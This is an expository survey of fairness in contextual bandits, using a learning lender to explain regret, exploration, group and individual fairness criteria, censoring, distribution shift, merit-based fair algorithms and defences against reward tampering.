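# Fairness constraints in contextual bandits and under distribution shift

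## The decision problem and the choice of a fairness criterion

Research on fairness in machine learning studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to constrain systems that treat some groups badly. Most of the early work dealt with a one-off task in which a program learns from a fixed table of past cases and then classifies new ones. Many systems in use, such as those of lenders, recruiters and advertising platforms, instead decide about people one at a time, observe the result of each decision, and adjust before the next person arrives. Computer scientists model such systems as contextual bandits. Two difficulties distinguish fair contextual bandits from fair classification. The system never observes what would have happened to the people it turned away, and the population it decides about may change after the system was last checked for fairness.

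### A lender that learns from its own loans

Suppose a lender offers one product, a small loan of fixed size, to applicants who arrive one at a time. The lender sees some features of each applicant (income, length of employment, past debts), accepts or rejects them, and later finds out whether the people it accepted repaid. It never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

This is a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which, each round, the system receives a set of features, picks one action and learns the reward of that action only. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and the literature calls the available actions arms. The lender has two arms, accept and reject. A lender with one loan to give and five applicants has five arms, one per applicant. The reward is the profit on the round, which is positive if the borrower repays, negative if the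 borrower defaults and zero if the lender rejects the applicant. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each set of features. One policy is to accept only applicants who earn over 30,000. Another is to accept all of those applicants and accept each of the others with a probability of one in twenty.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, measure a learner by its regret, the total reward it lost, over all rounds, against the best policy. Over T applicants,

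Regret = Σₜ f(xₜ, π*) − Σₜ f(xₜ, πₜ)

where xₜ stands for the features of applicant t, πₜ for the policy the lender used in that round, π* for the best policy, and f(x, π) for the average profit that policy π makes on an applicant with features x. A fairness rule shrinks the menu of policies, and the sensible comparison is then with the best policy that obeys the rule. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than T, since the loss per applicant then shrinks towards zero.

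A greedy lender, who always does whatever has paid best so far, can get stuck on the wrong decision. Foster and Rakhlin show this with a two-armed example that becomes a lending problem if we subtract a constant from both rewards. Suppose applicants of a certain type repay three times out of four, and the lender gains half a unit on a repaid loan and loses half a unit on a default. Lending to them earns a quarter of a unit on average. The lender tries one such loan. With probability one quarter the applicant defaults, and the lender's estimate for the whole type drops to minus a half. Rejection, which earns zero, now looks better, so the lender never lends to that type again and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Regret grows by a quarter of a unit with every such applicant. The greedy rule fails here because feedback is partial. If the lender could also see how rejected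 applicants would have done, the rule would soon recover.

So the lender has to balance exploring, or taking an action partly to learn from it, against exploiting, or taking the action that looks best now. The crudest method is to accept a random applicant now and then. A better one uses confidence intervals, which are ranges around an estimate that contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the lender picks in advance. With K arms, T rounds and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the interval that Foster and Rakhlin use after n trials of an arm extends √(2 log(2KT²/δ)/n) to either side of the observed average, so halving it takes four times as many loans. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) treats the top of each interval as the true value, so it retries an option that looks poor after three trials but not one that looks poor after five hundred. Ignoring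 constants, logarithms and the number of arms, its regret grows like √T, against T^(2/3) for random exploration, or roughly 100 against 460 over ten thousand rounds. No two applicants have quite the same features, so practical versions use a model to share information between them. LinUCB, the standard version, assumes the expected reward is a linear function of the features.

When a policy explores by making decisions about people, particular people bear the burden. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, ask when that burden falls disproportionately on one group. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) build their analysis in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* around just such a lender. They add that a policy that explores at random can give two applicants with similar features different answers, which could breach European non-discrimination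 law. Exploration can also be slow to help. In experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues that they cite, exploring policies overtook a deterministic one only at the fiftieth time step.

A lender that refuses to explore does a different kind of harm, because it knows least about the groups that lenders used to exclude. With 400 past loans to one group and 25 to another, its confidence interval for the second is four times as wide. If it also records every refusal as a default avoided, its data will seem to justify the exclusion. There is some evidence that exploring helps. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Li and colleagues tested a UCB rule for granting job interviews on the records of 88,666 applications at a Fortune 500 firm. The rule more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected and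 also raised the quality of the selection, measured by likelihood of hire. Ordinary supervised learning also improved hiring rates, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. However, the gain in diversity was a by-product of the UCB rule's bonus for uncertainty, which would not help a group that the lender already has plenty of data on but serves badly.

The discussion so far assumes that the lender learns online, alternating between acting and learning, and can therefore choose whom to learn about. An auditor, or a risk department before launch, often has only logged data, meaning a fixed set of features, decisions and repayments recorded under an earlier policy, and must learn without interacting with applicants. These records can show much about people similar to those the earlier policy accepted. They contain no repayment outcomes for people it always refused, and no statistical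 method can supply those outcomes without an assumption. The advantage of using logged data is that nobody has to be experimented on, and the auditor can reject a bad policy before it affects anyone.

### Four criteria for groups

Gajane and colleagues point out that low regret is no evidence of fairness, so fairness has to be a separate requirement. This requirement is based on a protected attribute, a feature such as sex or race that defines the groups between which fairness is required. Hiding the attribute from the lender does not work because other features usually allow a program to predict it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They call this approach "fairness through unawareness".

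Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates only among people who would have the good outcome, here those who would repay. This rate is called the true positive rate. Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender accepts. Hardt and colleagues introduced the last two criteria.

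Calibration by group is a requirement on the lender's scores. Among people with a score of 0.7, 70% of those in group A and 70% of those in group B should repay. The closest criterion for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity, which requires accepted applicants to repay at the same rate in every group.

These four definitions express different ideas, as a numerical example shows. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The shares who would repay, 0.60 and 0.40, are the groups' base rates. One lender is perfect and accepts exactly the people who would repay. Another must accept 50 people from each group and picks them as well as possible.

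| | Perfect lender, group A | Perfect lender, group B | 50 from each, group A | 50 from each, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Share of accepted who repay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Errors | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The perfect lender makes no mistakes, has no regret and meets equalized odds, yet its acceptance rates differ by 0.20. Accepting 50 people from each group closes that gap but causes ten errors in each group and violates both equalized odds and equal opportunity. The lender turns away ten people in group A who would have repaid and makes ten loans in group B that go bad, which costs it money and probably doesn't help the borrowers. Changing the common acceptance level can shift errors between the groups, but the total never drops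 below twenty. With 60 accepted from each group, all twenty errors fall in B, and with 40, all twenty fall in A. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that, in general, equal acceptance rates force the error of at least one group to be at least half the base-rate gap, and *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on the two groups' joint error.

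Real lenders are imperfect, and for them the conflict spreads. Suppose the lender accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups, so that equalized odds holds. It then accepts 56 people from group A, of whom 48 repay, and 44 from group B, of whom 32 repay. Acceptance rates differ by 0.12. Repayment among the accepted differs too, 86% against 73%. The first gap follows from an identity in Asiaee and Aryan (2026), *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*:

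acceptance rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

When error rates are equal across groups, the gap in acceptance rates equals the gap in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the lender accepts good and bad risks at the same rate, in which case its features do not help it distinguish them.

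Calibration also conflicts with equal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can be calibrated within each group and also give repayers the same average score in both groups, and defaulters likewise, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. To see why in the lender's case, let p be the average score of people who would repay and q that of people who would default. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal its base rate, so 0.6p + 0.4q = 0.6 in group A and 0.4p + 0.6q = 0.4 in group B. Subtracting gives p − q = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. The theorem also has an approximate version, in which satisfying the conditions approximately still requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

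The best-known dispute over a risk score concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the chance of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues criticised it because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Later analysts replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, which can be true even when the error rates differ.

Decisions based on a calibrated score can still be less reliable for one group than for another. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applies the most accurate unconstrained rule to FICO scores, the standard American credit scores. Among accepted applicants, 91% of white people and 79% of Black people repaid. This is probably because a group whose accepted applicants score just above the cut-off repays less often than one whose accepted applicants score well above it. A rule that equalised repayment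 rates across groups, both among accepted and among rejected applicants, lowered accuracy only slightly on these data, from 0.8819 to 0.8676.

### What speaks for each

Demographic parity has a practical advantage, since it is the only one of the four criteria that a lender can check from its decisions alone, without waiting for outcomes. It is also the closest to the law. Asiaee and Aryan trace it to anti-discrimination law and the doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns rules that look neutral but burden one group. The "80% rule", a version from the legal literature, compares acceptance rates as a ratio. The perfect lender above, with acceptance rates of 40% and 60%, would fail it because the lower rate is only two-thirds of the higher.

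The deeper argument for parity is that the outcomes themselves can reflect discrimination. Lee and colleagues give the example of job-market discrimination that raises women's actual credit risk. A lender with equal error rates still passes this disadvantage on. How much of an existing inequality a lender should correct is a value judgement, and someone who thinks it should correct a lot has reason to prefer parity.

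Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to parity. The first, which goes back to Dwork and colleagues, is that parity fixes how many people the lender accepts but not which ones. The lender could take its 50 best applicants from group A and draw 50 at random from group B. The acceptance rates would match, but about 30 of the 50 loans to group B would go bad, and 20 good applicants in that group would be turned down. A lender with little data on group B might do this without malice. The objection is therefore more serious in a bandit than elsewhere, because a bandit often starts with little data on one group. The second objection is that parity rules out even the perfect lender when base rates differ.

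A lender that predicts repayment perfectly always satisfies equalized odds, and a lender comes closer to this ideal by predicting better. The criterion also penalises a model that is accurate only for the majority. Hardt and colleagues argue that it moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can reduce it by collecting better features. Equal opportunity keeps the part that matters most to applicants, the chance of a loan for someone who would repay it, and leaves the lender more room to make a profit. But both criteria refer to everyone who would repay, including those the lender rejected, so a lender cannot compute its true positive rate from its own records. A useless rule that rejects everybody also satisfies both criteria.

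With calibrated scores, a 0.7 means the same thing in every group. Without calibration, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, decision-makers have an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently according to their group. But calibration alone is a weak protection. Suppose the base rates are 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and every applicant's score is their group's base rate. These scores are calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts all of group A and nobody from group B.

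Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one criterion over the others, and the arithmetic does not determine which to use. For a lender with trustworthy repayment records, equal opportunity seems the easiest to defend. If the records reflect past discrimination, parity regains much of its appeal.

### Individuals, options and time

All four criteria constrain averages over groups. Chouldechova and Roth say that such criteria need no assumptions about the data and are easy to verify, but promise nothing to any one person or to a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the 50 people accepted from group B might all be men. Individual criteria constrain how particular pairs of people are treated. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) requires similar treatment for people who are similar with respect to the task, while *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) forbids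 favouring a worse applicant over a better one. Such promises mean more to the person concerned, but they require someone to supply the measure of similarity or assume a good deal about how features relate to merit. A compromise is to impose a group criterion on a very large family of overlapping subgroups. This needs no measure of similarity, but it still protects only averages over these much finer groups.

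In a bandit problem, the designer must also decide who should be treated fairly. Huang, Labille and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits*, describe a system that recommends teaching videos. Alice and Bob have the same grade and the same marks, but the video chosen for Alice yields a learning gain of 0.60 and the one chosen for Bob yields 0.80. A rule that shows videos with female and male speakers equally often is fair to the videos, which are the arms, but leaves this difference unchanged. Huang and colleagues want fairness to the students, so they require equal average reward for both groups of students. For the lender, whether the arms are people depends on the set-up. When applicants arrive one at a time, the arms are "accept" and "reject", which are not owed fairness. When five applicants compete for one loan, the arms are the applicants, so a constraint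 on arms limits how the lender can treat them.

Huang and colleagues constrain averages over time, whereas the constraints on arms that they review apply in every round. Suppose the lender accepts 50 of every 100 applicants from group A, but 30 of the first 100 from group B and 70 of the next 100. Both groups have the same acceptance rate over the whole period, but the people refused in the first batch don't benefit from the higher rate in the second. A constraint on every round would protect them, because the policy used in round t would have to meet the criterion over the whole population, whoever applies in that round. This constraint is stricter, and it is hardest to meet early on, when the lender knows least. Under either constraint, the lender has to estimate from limited data whether it complies, so it can usually offer only a high-probability guarantee, meaning that the constraint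 holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Three things called censoring

Anyone who searches this literature for "censoring" will find papers on three unrelated problems.

Censoring can mean deliberately transforming the features so that nobody can predict the protected attribute from them, which is more plainly called attribute removal. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) uses the term in its title, and *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) explains the idea. One network transforms the features, and a second, the adversary, is trained to recover the sensitive information from the result. The first network is trained to make the adversary fail.

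Some authors also call the lender's missing outcomes censored, but the more exact term is selective labels, which means that outcomes are seen only for people the system accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives hiring and lending as typical cases and shows analytically that naive ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness.

The oldest usage comes from medical statistics, where a right-censored outcome is one that had not happened by the time the data were collected. This occurs when a study ends before the event or when researchers lose track of a person. Zhang and Weiss (2022) brought the concept into the study of fairness in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*. In a summary of that work, Zhang (2022) objects that fairness researchers tend to discard censored cases or ignore that they are incomplete, and that both practices bias their results.

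Suppose the lender made 100 three-year loans last January, and by December 8 have defaulted and 92 are still running. The default rate is 100% if the running loans are excluded and 8%, which is surely too low, if they are counted as repaid. If the lender began serving group B only recently, its loans to that group are newer, and either method will distort the comparison between groups. The lender already knows that borrowers with running loans have paid for eleven months, and it will learn more with time. A rejected applicant has no loan, so waiting will not show whether they would have repaid.

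### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the population a policy was built on and the one it is used on. Kinds of shift differ in what changes and what stays fixed, and knowing what stays fixed is more useful.

Under covariate shift, the mix of applicants' features changes, but people with given features repay as often as before. For example, if the lender advertises at a university, its applicants become younger, but a 22-year-old with a given income is as likely to repay as before. Under what Asiaee and Aryan call demographic shift, the group sizes change while the distribution within each group stays the same. If the lender's 200 applicants used to split evenly between the groups and now include 40 from A and 160 from B, the share who would repay falls from 50% to 44%, although neither group's repayment rate has changed.

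Base rates may also change within groups, and by different amounts. A recession that hits one industry, for example, will raise defaults most in the group that works there. Asiaee and Aryan study the case in which only the proportions of repayers and defaulters in each group change, so repayers still resemble earlier repayers in their group, and defaulters resemble earlier defaulters. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) mentions medical examples such as new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better and a new contraceptive pill that affects women and not men. It also notes that engineers often create such shifts themselves by over- or undersampling some outcomes when they assemble a training set.

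Finally, the relation between features and outcomes may change. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this change. It defines them as differences between subgroups, but they apply equally to differences over time. Under outcome shift, people with the same features have different chances of the outcome, as when steady employment no longer predicts repayment because whole firms are closing. Under presentation shift, the base rate stays the same but people with the same outcome come to have different features, for instance because good borrowers have moved to freelance work and no longer show a regular salary. In both cases the lender's old records become misleading, and applications alone may not reveal the shift. Under outcome shift, new applicants can have exactly the same features as the old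 ones, so the lender may not notice the change until loans start to fail.

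## Learning without favouring a weaker candidate

A lender that is still learning can treat people unfairly even when neither the applicants nor the economy changes, because it acts on estimates that may be wrong. If several applicants compete for one loan, a lender that uses UCB will sometimes give it to the person less likely to repay. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds would be excellent, but the lender could still have given the loan in 10,000 of those rounds to a candidate whose expected reward was 0.1 lower than that of someone it refused.

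### The definition

Joseph and colleagues wanted a promise that covers every one of those rounds. In their model, one applicant from each of k groups arrives in every round, and the lender picks one of them. Each group j has its own unknown function fⱼ, which gives the expected reward for an applicant with features xⱼ. They call a learner δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of arms i and j:

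πᵢ > πⱼ only if fᵢ(xᵢ) > fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the lender picks arm i in that round, given everything it has seen so far. So one candidate may be more likely than another to get the loan only if that candidate's true expected reward is higher.

The condition forbids favouring the weaker candidate but does not require the lender to favour the stronger one, so a lender that always draws lots satisfies it. It also sets no target for groups, so applicants from group B may get fewer loans if they are worse risks on average. But whenever one of them is at least as good a risk as the rival from group A, the lender must not favour the rival.

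A lender that already knew the functions could obey this rule without losing profit, because the most profitable policy picks the best candidate and can break ties at random. Obeying it is harder when the lender has to learn the functions. An ordinary learner favours a candidate either because its estimate for that candidate is higher or because the estimate is uncertain and the lender wants to improve it. Neither reason shows that the candidate is better, so a δ-fair lender must give two candidates equal chances until it has strong evidence about which is the better risk.

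### Chained confidence intervals

Joseph and colleagues propose FairBandits, a modification of UCB. The algorithm is easiest to follow without individual features, so suppose the lender has sorted applicants into classes and cannot tell people within a class apart. Each round, one teacher, one driver, one cook and one student compete for a single loan. The lender uses earlier loans to compute a confidence interval for each class's expected reward.

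| Candidate | Confidence interval | Chance of the loan under FairBandits | Chance of the loan under UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.62 to 0.80 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Driver | 0.55 to 0.70 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Cook | 0.40 to 0.58 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Student | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

UCB picks the teacher, whose upper bound of 0.80 is the highest. FairBandits must give the teacher and the driver equal chances, because their intervals overlap and the driver might be the better risk. The driver's interval also overlaps the cook's, so those two need equal chances as well. The teacher and the cook must therefore have equal chances, even though their intervals don't overlap and the lender can be confident that the teacher is better.

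Joseph and colleagues call two arms linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them. In each round the algorithm finds the arm with the highest upper bound and picks one at random, with equal probability, from all the arms chained to it. The student's interval lies below all the others, so the lender drops that class permanently. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value in every round. The algorithm is then fair, because everyone outside the chained group is a worse risk than everyone in it, and everyone in the group has an equal chance of being picked.

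If the true values lie at the midpoints of the intervals, the lottery earns 0.61 on average, while choosing the teacher every time would earn 0.71. This gap narrows as the lender makes more loans. If the midpoints stay where they are and the intervals shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of loans, the cooks drop out of the lottery once the lender has made about one and a half times as many loans to each class. The drivers drop out at a little under four times as many.

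### Why many candidates are expensive

With k arms and T rounds, the regret of FairBandits is at most of order √(k³T), ignoring logarithms. After t rounds, each class still in the lottery has received about t/k loans, so its interval is roughly √(k/t) wide. A chain can run through k intervals, so the worst class in the lottery may be k√(k/t) worse than the best. Summing this over T rounds gives the bound, k√(kT). The average loss per round therefore becomes small only when T is well above k³. For an ordinary learner, with regret of order √(kT), the threshold is k. With ten classes, the thresholds are 1,000 rounds for FairBandits and 10 for an ordinary learner.

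Joseph and colleagues prove that no δ-fair learner can do better in general than this algorithm. In their hard case, the possible expected rewards run from one third to two thirds in steps of 1/(3k). Each class has one of two adjacent values, with equal probability, so any two neighbouring classes are tied with probability one quarter. Distinguishing two adjacent values takes about k² observations of a class. Until the lender has that many, any neighbours might be tied, so it has to choose uniformly at random among all k classes. Each class then gets only one loan every k rounds on average, so the lender has to keep choosing at random for about k³ rounds. During that time it earns about a half per round, although the best class would earn about two thirds.

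The same lower bounds apply to a weaker definition that requires equal chances only for candidates with exactly equal expected rewards.

### Knowing what it knows

When applicants have individual features, how much fairness slows learning depends on the kind of function that links those features to repayment. Joseph and colleagues work out this dependence by connecting fair bandits to "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, an older model of prediction. A KWIK learner receives one case at a time and must either predict the expected outcome to within a small error ε or output "I don't know". It sees an outcome only when it outputs "I don't know", and its KWIK bound is the maximum number of times it can do so.

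A lender can turn KWIK learners into a fair policy by running one for each group. If any learner outputs "I don't know" for a current applicant, the lender chooses among all the applicants by lottery. Otherwise, it extends each prediction by ε on either side to form an interval and chains the intervals as before. If the KWIK bound is small, few rounds use this lottery, and regret stays low.

A fair learner can also be converted into a predictor that may answer "I don't know". Suppose a fair lender chooses between two applicants, and we want to predict the first applicant's expected reward. We present the lender with a series of imaginary rivals whose expected rewards are 0, ε, 2ε and so on, and record the chances it would give each side. Because the lender is fair, it can favour one side only if that side has the higher expected reward. The point at which its preference switches therefore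 reveals the applicant's expected reward. If it gives equal chances against two or more different rivals, we answer "I don't know". At least one of those rivals differs clearly from the applicant, so the lender loses some reward by giving equal chances, and a lender with low regret cannot do this often. A fair learner with low regret thus has to learn how good the candidates it turns down are, whereas an ordinary learner only needs to find a good one.

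Because of this link, results about KWIK learning carry over to fair learning. If expected reward is a linear function of d features, a fair learner's regret is at most of order T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5), or k³ if that is larger, again ignoring logarithms. This bound is worse than those for ordinary learning but still polynomial.

Fairness increases regret much more when the rule to be learned is a conjunction. A conjunction is a rule such as "repays if the applicant has a degree, a clean driving record and no previous default", where the lender doesn't know which of d yes-or-no features the rule includes. An ordinary learner can start by requiring every feature and drop a requirement whenever somebody who lacks that feature repays. Its regret grows only in proportion to d, but while learning it accepts some people and refuses others who are just as good, which δ-fairness forbids. Any δ-fair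 learner can have regret of order 2^d, because there is a sequence of 2^d − 1 cases on which a KWIK learner has to answer "I don't know" every time. With 20 features, 2^d is about a million.

### Larger pools of candidates

Assuming exactly one applicant per group and one loan per round makes people compete unnecessarily. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption. It assumes that a single linear function gives everyone's expected reward, allows up to k candidates in a round from any mix of groups, and lets the lender pick one, a fixed number m, or as many as it likes. The algorithm works down the chains from the top, accepting everyone in each chain until it reaches one with more candidates than remaining loans. It then draws lots within that chain. With two loans for the four candidates above, the teacher, the driver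 and the cook would each have a two-thirds chance of getting one. With three loans, all three would get one.

When the algorithm picks one candidate per round, regret is of order dk√T. If each group has its own function, the method can stack the functions into one with dk features, and regret is then of order dk²√T. With five groups and ten features, the average loss in that case starts to fall after about 62,500 rounds, compared with nearly 16 million under the earlier bound. The unrestricted case may be the most useful for a lender. The algorithm accepts everyone chained to a candidate whose upper bound is above zero, and with high probability it rejects no one whose loan would be profitable on average.

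These bounds still grow with k. For very large pools, the paper treats the options as a continuous convex set, such as a square in the space of features. A linear reward is always highest at a corner of such a set, so only the corners matter for finding the best option. Regret depends on the reward gap, the difference in expected reward between the best corner and the second best. The algorithm picks the best corner if the intervals for the top two don't overlap, and otherwise picks at random from the whole set. Its regret is at most of order log T divided by the square of the gap. The paper also proves that, on a square, every fair algorithm can face regret of order one over the gap. Shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the upper bound by 100 and the lower bound by 10.

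If the gap is zero, fair learning can fail altogether. When the options form a circle, every point has neighbours that no finite amount of data can distinguish from it. These neighbours link every point on the circle to every other, so the lender has to pick at random forever. A learner without the fairness constraint avoids this problem because a point next to the best one is almost as good.

Some researchers think the definition is too weak because it lets a lender that has finished learning always choose the best candidate. *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (2017) considers two arms with expected rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, where the second turns out better 40% of the time. Merit fairness permits always choosing the first arm, whereas calibrated fairness requires a 60/40 split. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021) makes each arm's share of selections proportional to its merit,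 using a merit function that the designer supplies. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to picking several arms at once. In that paper, a method that mostly chose the arms with the highest estimates gave them far more than their share and rarely selected the rest. Proportional shares make sense for sellers or video makers who return every day and want exposure, but they are harder to defend for a loan, where giving the weaker applicant 40% of the chances means more defaults.

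All of these rules are based on an action's immediate reward. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes an extension that compares long-term rewards instead, for settings where a decision affects later options.

### Similar applicants, similar chances

Merit fairness compares people who compete with each other, so it cannot protect one applicant relative to the next when they arrive one at a time. The similarity principle of *Fairness Through Awareness* can. Let p(x) be the probability of accepting an applicant with features x, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rule is

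|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every possible pair of applicants, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between their features and L is a number that the designer picks. A small L is strict, and L = 0 gives everyone the same chance. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) works out how much a learner loses under the Lipschitz condition when there are two arms and rewards are linear. Unlike δ-fairness, this condition changes even the best policy. An unconstrained lender accepts everyone on the profitable side of a boundary and nobody on the other side, so two almost identical applicants can get opposite answers. Under the Lipschitz condition, the probability of acceptance has to rise gradually from 0 to 1, which creates a zone around the boundary where the lender accepts at random. The paper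 proves that this zone lies within a distance of 1/L of the boundary. Further away, the best fair policy is the same as the unconstrained one.

Suppose income x is the only feature, incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected profit on a loan is x − 0.5, and L is 5. The best fair policy rejects everyone below 0.4, accepts everyone above 0.6, and raises the probability of acceptance steadily in between. Applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 have chances of 45% and 55%, whereas an unconstrained lender would reject the first and accept the second. The constraint reduces the lender's profit by about 1.3%, and doubling L would cut that loss to a quarter. In general, once L is large enough, the loss is of order 1/L², because the width of the middle zone and the average loss per applicant inside it both shrink in proportion to 1/L.

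The lender can check this condition without knowing anything about repayment, because it concerns only the policy. The lender can therefore be certain of complying from the first round, whereas δ-fairness has a chance of failure. But the condition equalises only the chances of getting a loan, so the decisions can still differ and the legal worry about random decisions remains.

Learning the best fair policy is where the number of features begins to hurt. Xue and colleagues give algorithms whose regret, measured against the best fair policy, is of order

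√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1))

with the second term applying only from d = 4. For distance measured as the sum of the differences in each feature, they also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten features and a million rounds the second term is about 215,000 and the first is 1,000. The average loss per round then falls so slowly that halving it takes 512 times as many applicants.

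This is because the best fair policy depends on who applies. At the boundary a loan breaks even, so the acceptance probability there has no direct effect on profit, but it limits what the lender can do on either side. A high probability is more profitable where many good risks sit just above the boundary and few bad risks sit just below it, but a low one may be better elsewhere. The lender therefore has to learn how the best probability varies along the boundary, which has d − 1 dimensions. When the boundary has three or more dimensions, the error after n applicants shrinks only like n^(−1/(d−1)), and summing it over T rounds gives the second term. With three features the sum is still of order √T, so the threshold is four features.

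This loss would remain even if the lender knew every applicant's probability of repayment, because the lender still would not know the mix of applicants. Old applications would probably help, since their features show that mix even where the lender refused the loan.

The figure of 215,000 is also a worst case. In simulations with four features and a symmetric population, where the best probability is one half all along the boundary, regret grew roughly like √T. When Xue and colleagues built a population in which that probability varies, regret grew like T^0.65, close to the predicted two-thirds power. They also tested the method on Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Relaxing L from 0.25 to 4 raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% after 32,768 rounds. On a second dataset, about employment, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 57.5%. The stricter constraint seems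 to reduce accuracy only modestly here, but the tests compressed each person's record into three statistical summaries and used those to measure similarity. A real lender would have to argue that its distance measure reflects what matters for a loan.

### When somebody tampers with the rewards

If a learner uses observed rewards to justify unequal treatment, people have a motive to manipulate those rewards. Zhang and Wang (2026) study this problem in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, for platforms that choose which seller or video maker to show each visitor. The arms are fixed, and the visitor's profile is the context. Their fairness condition is the same one-sided merit rule, but it must hold for all possible contexts at once, including those that never occur, with probability at least 1 − δ.

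Without an attacker, this stronger promise adds little regret. For linear rewards and δ of order 1/T, the best possible regret rises from order log T to order log² T. An ordinary learner's estimates are off by about 1/√t after t rounds, so it makes mistakes only in contexts where two arms are that close. These are about 1/√t of all contexts, and each mistake loses about 1/√t in reward. The expected loss is then about 1/t per round, which adds up to order log T. A fair learner needs error margins that hold for all contexts and rounds at once. These are wider, about √(log T/t), and the same calculation gives log² T. For a million rounds, log² T is about 190 and log T is about 14. Both rates assume that near-ties are rare and that every arm is clearly the best choice for some share of visitors. The k³ result needs neither assumption.

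Zhang and Wang then let an attacker alter the observed rewards by a total amount C over all T rounds. Suppose two video makers are equally good for a certain kind of viewer, and the attacker lowers the early ratings of one of them. The algorithm estimates that this maker is worse and stops showing that maker's videos to those viewers, so it collects no further evidence that could correct the mistake. Even if C grows only like a power of log T, the attack can make the number of unfair decisions grow in proportion to T. Because the two makers are equally good, the platform loses no reward and its regret grows no faster than before, so a platform that monitors only its revenue would not notice the unfairness. Other attacks with a similarly small C cause both lasting unfairness and regret proportional to T.

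The attacker knows the true reward functions and sees each choice before altering the result. For linear rewards, the defence is simple. The learner explores at random for longer, by an amount proportional to C, and requires a larger difference before it favours anyone, with an extra margin proportional to C/t. The learner then stays fair under attack, and its regret is of order log² T + C, which is the best possible.

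In a simulation with ten arms, 10,000 rounds and an attack budget of 200, the attacker targeted five arms and tried to make their average reward look like −4. The fair algorithm deteriorated badly without the defence, and adding it led to much lower regret and far fewer unfair decisions. The main limitation is that the learner has to know the attacker's budget, C, in advance. A lender that buys loans from several brokers might face such an attack if one broker secretly covered its clients' first missed payments, and the lender would have to guess how much the broker was willing to spend.

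### Merit as the records show it

Merit fairness is open to the obvious objection that it treats measured reward as merit. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*. They assume an accurate relation between features and true quality and do not claim to correct past injustice or biased data.

Part of the objection can be answered because the definition compares expected rewards rather than features. It can therefore handle features that mean different things in different groups. For example, in college admissions, a test score may be less informative about applicants from wealthy families who can pay for tutors. A learner that fits a separate function for each group can detect this from outcomes.

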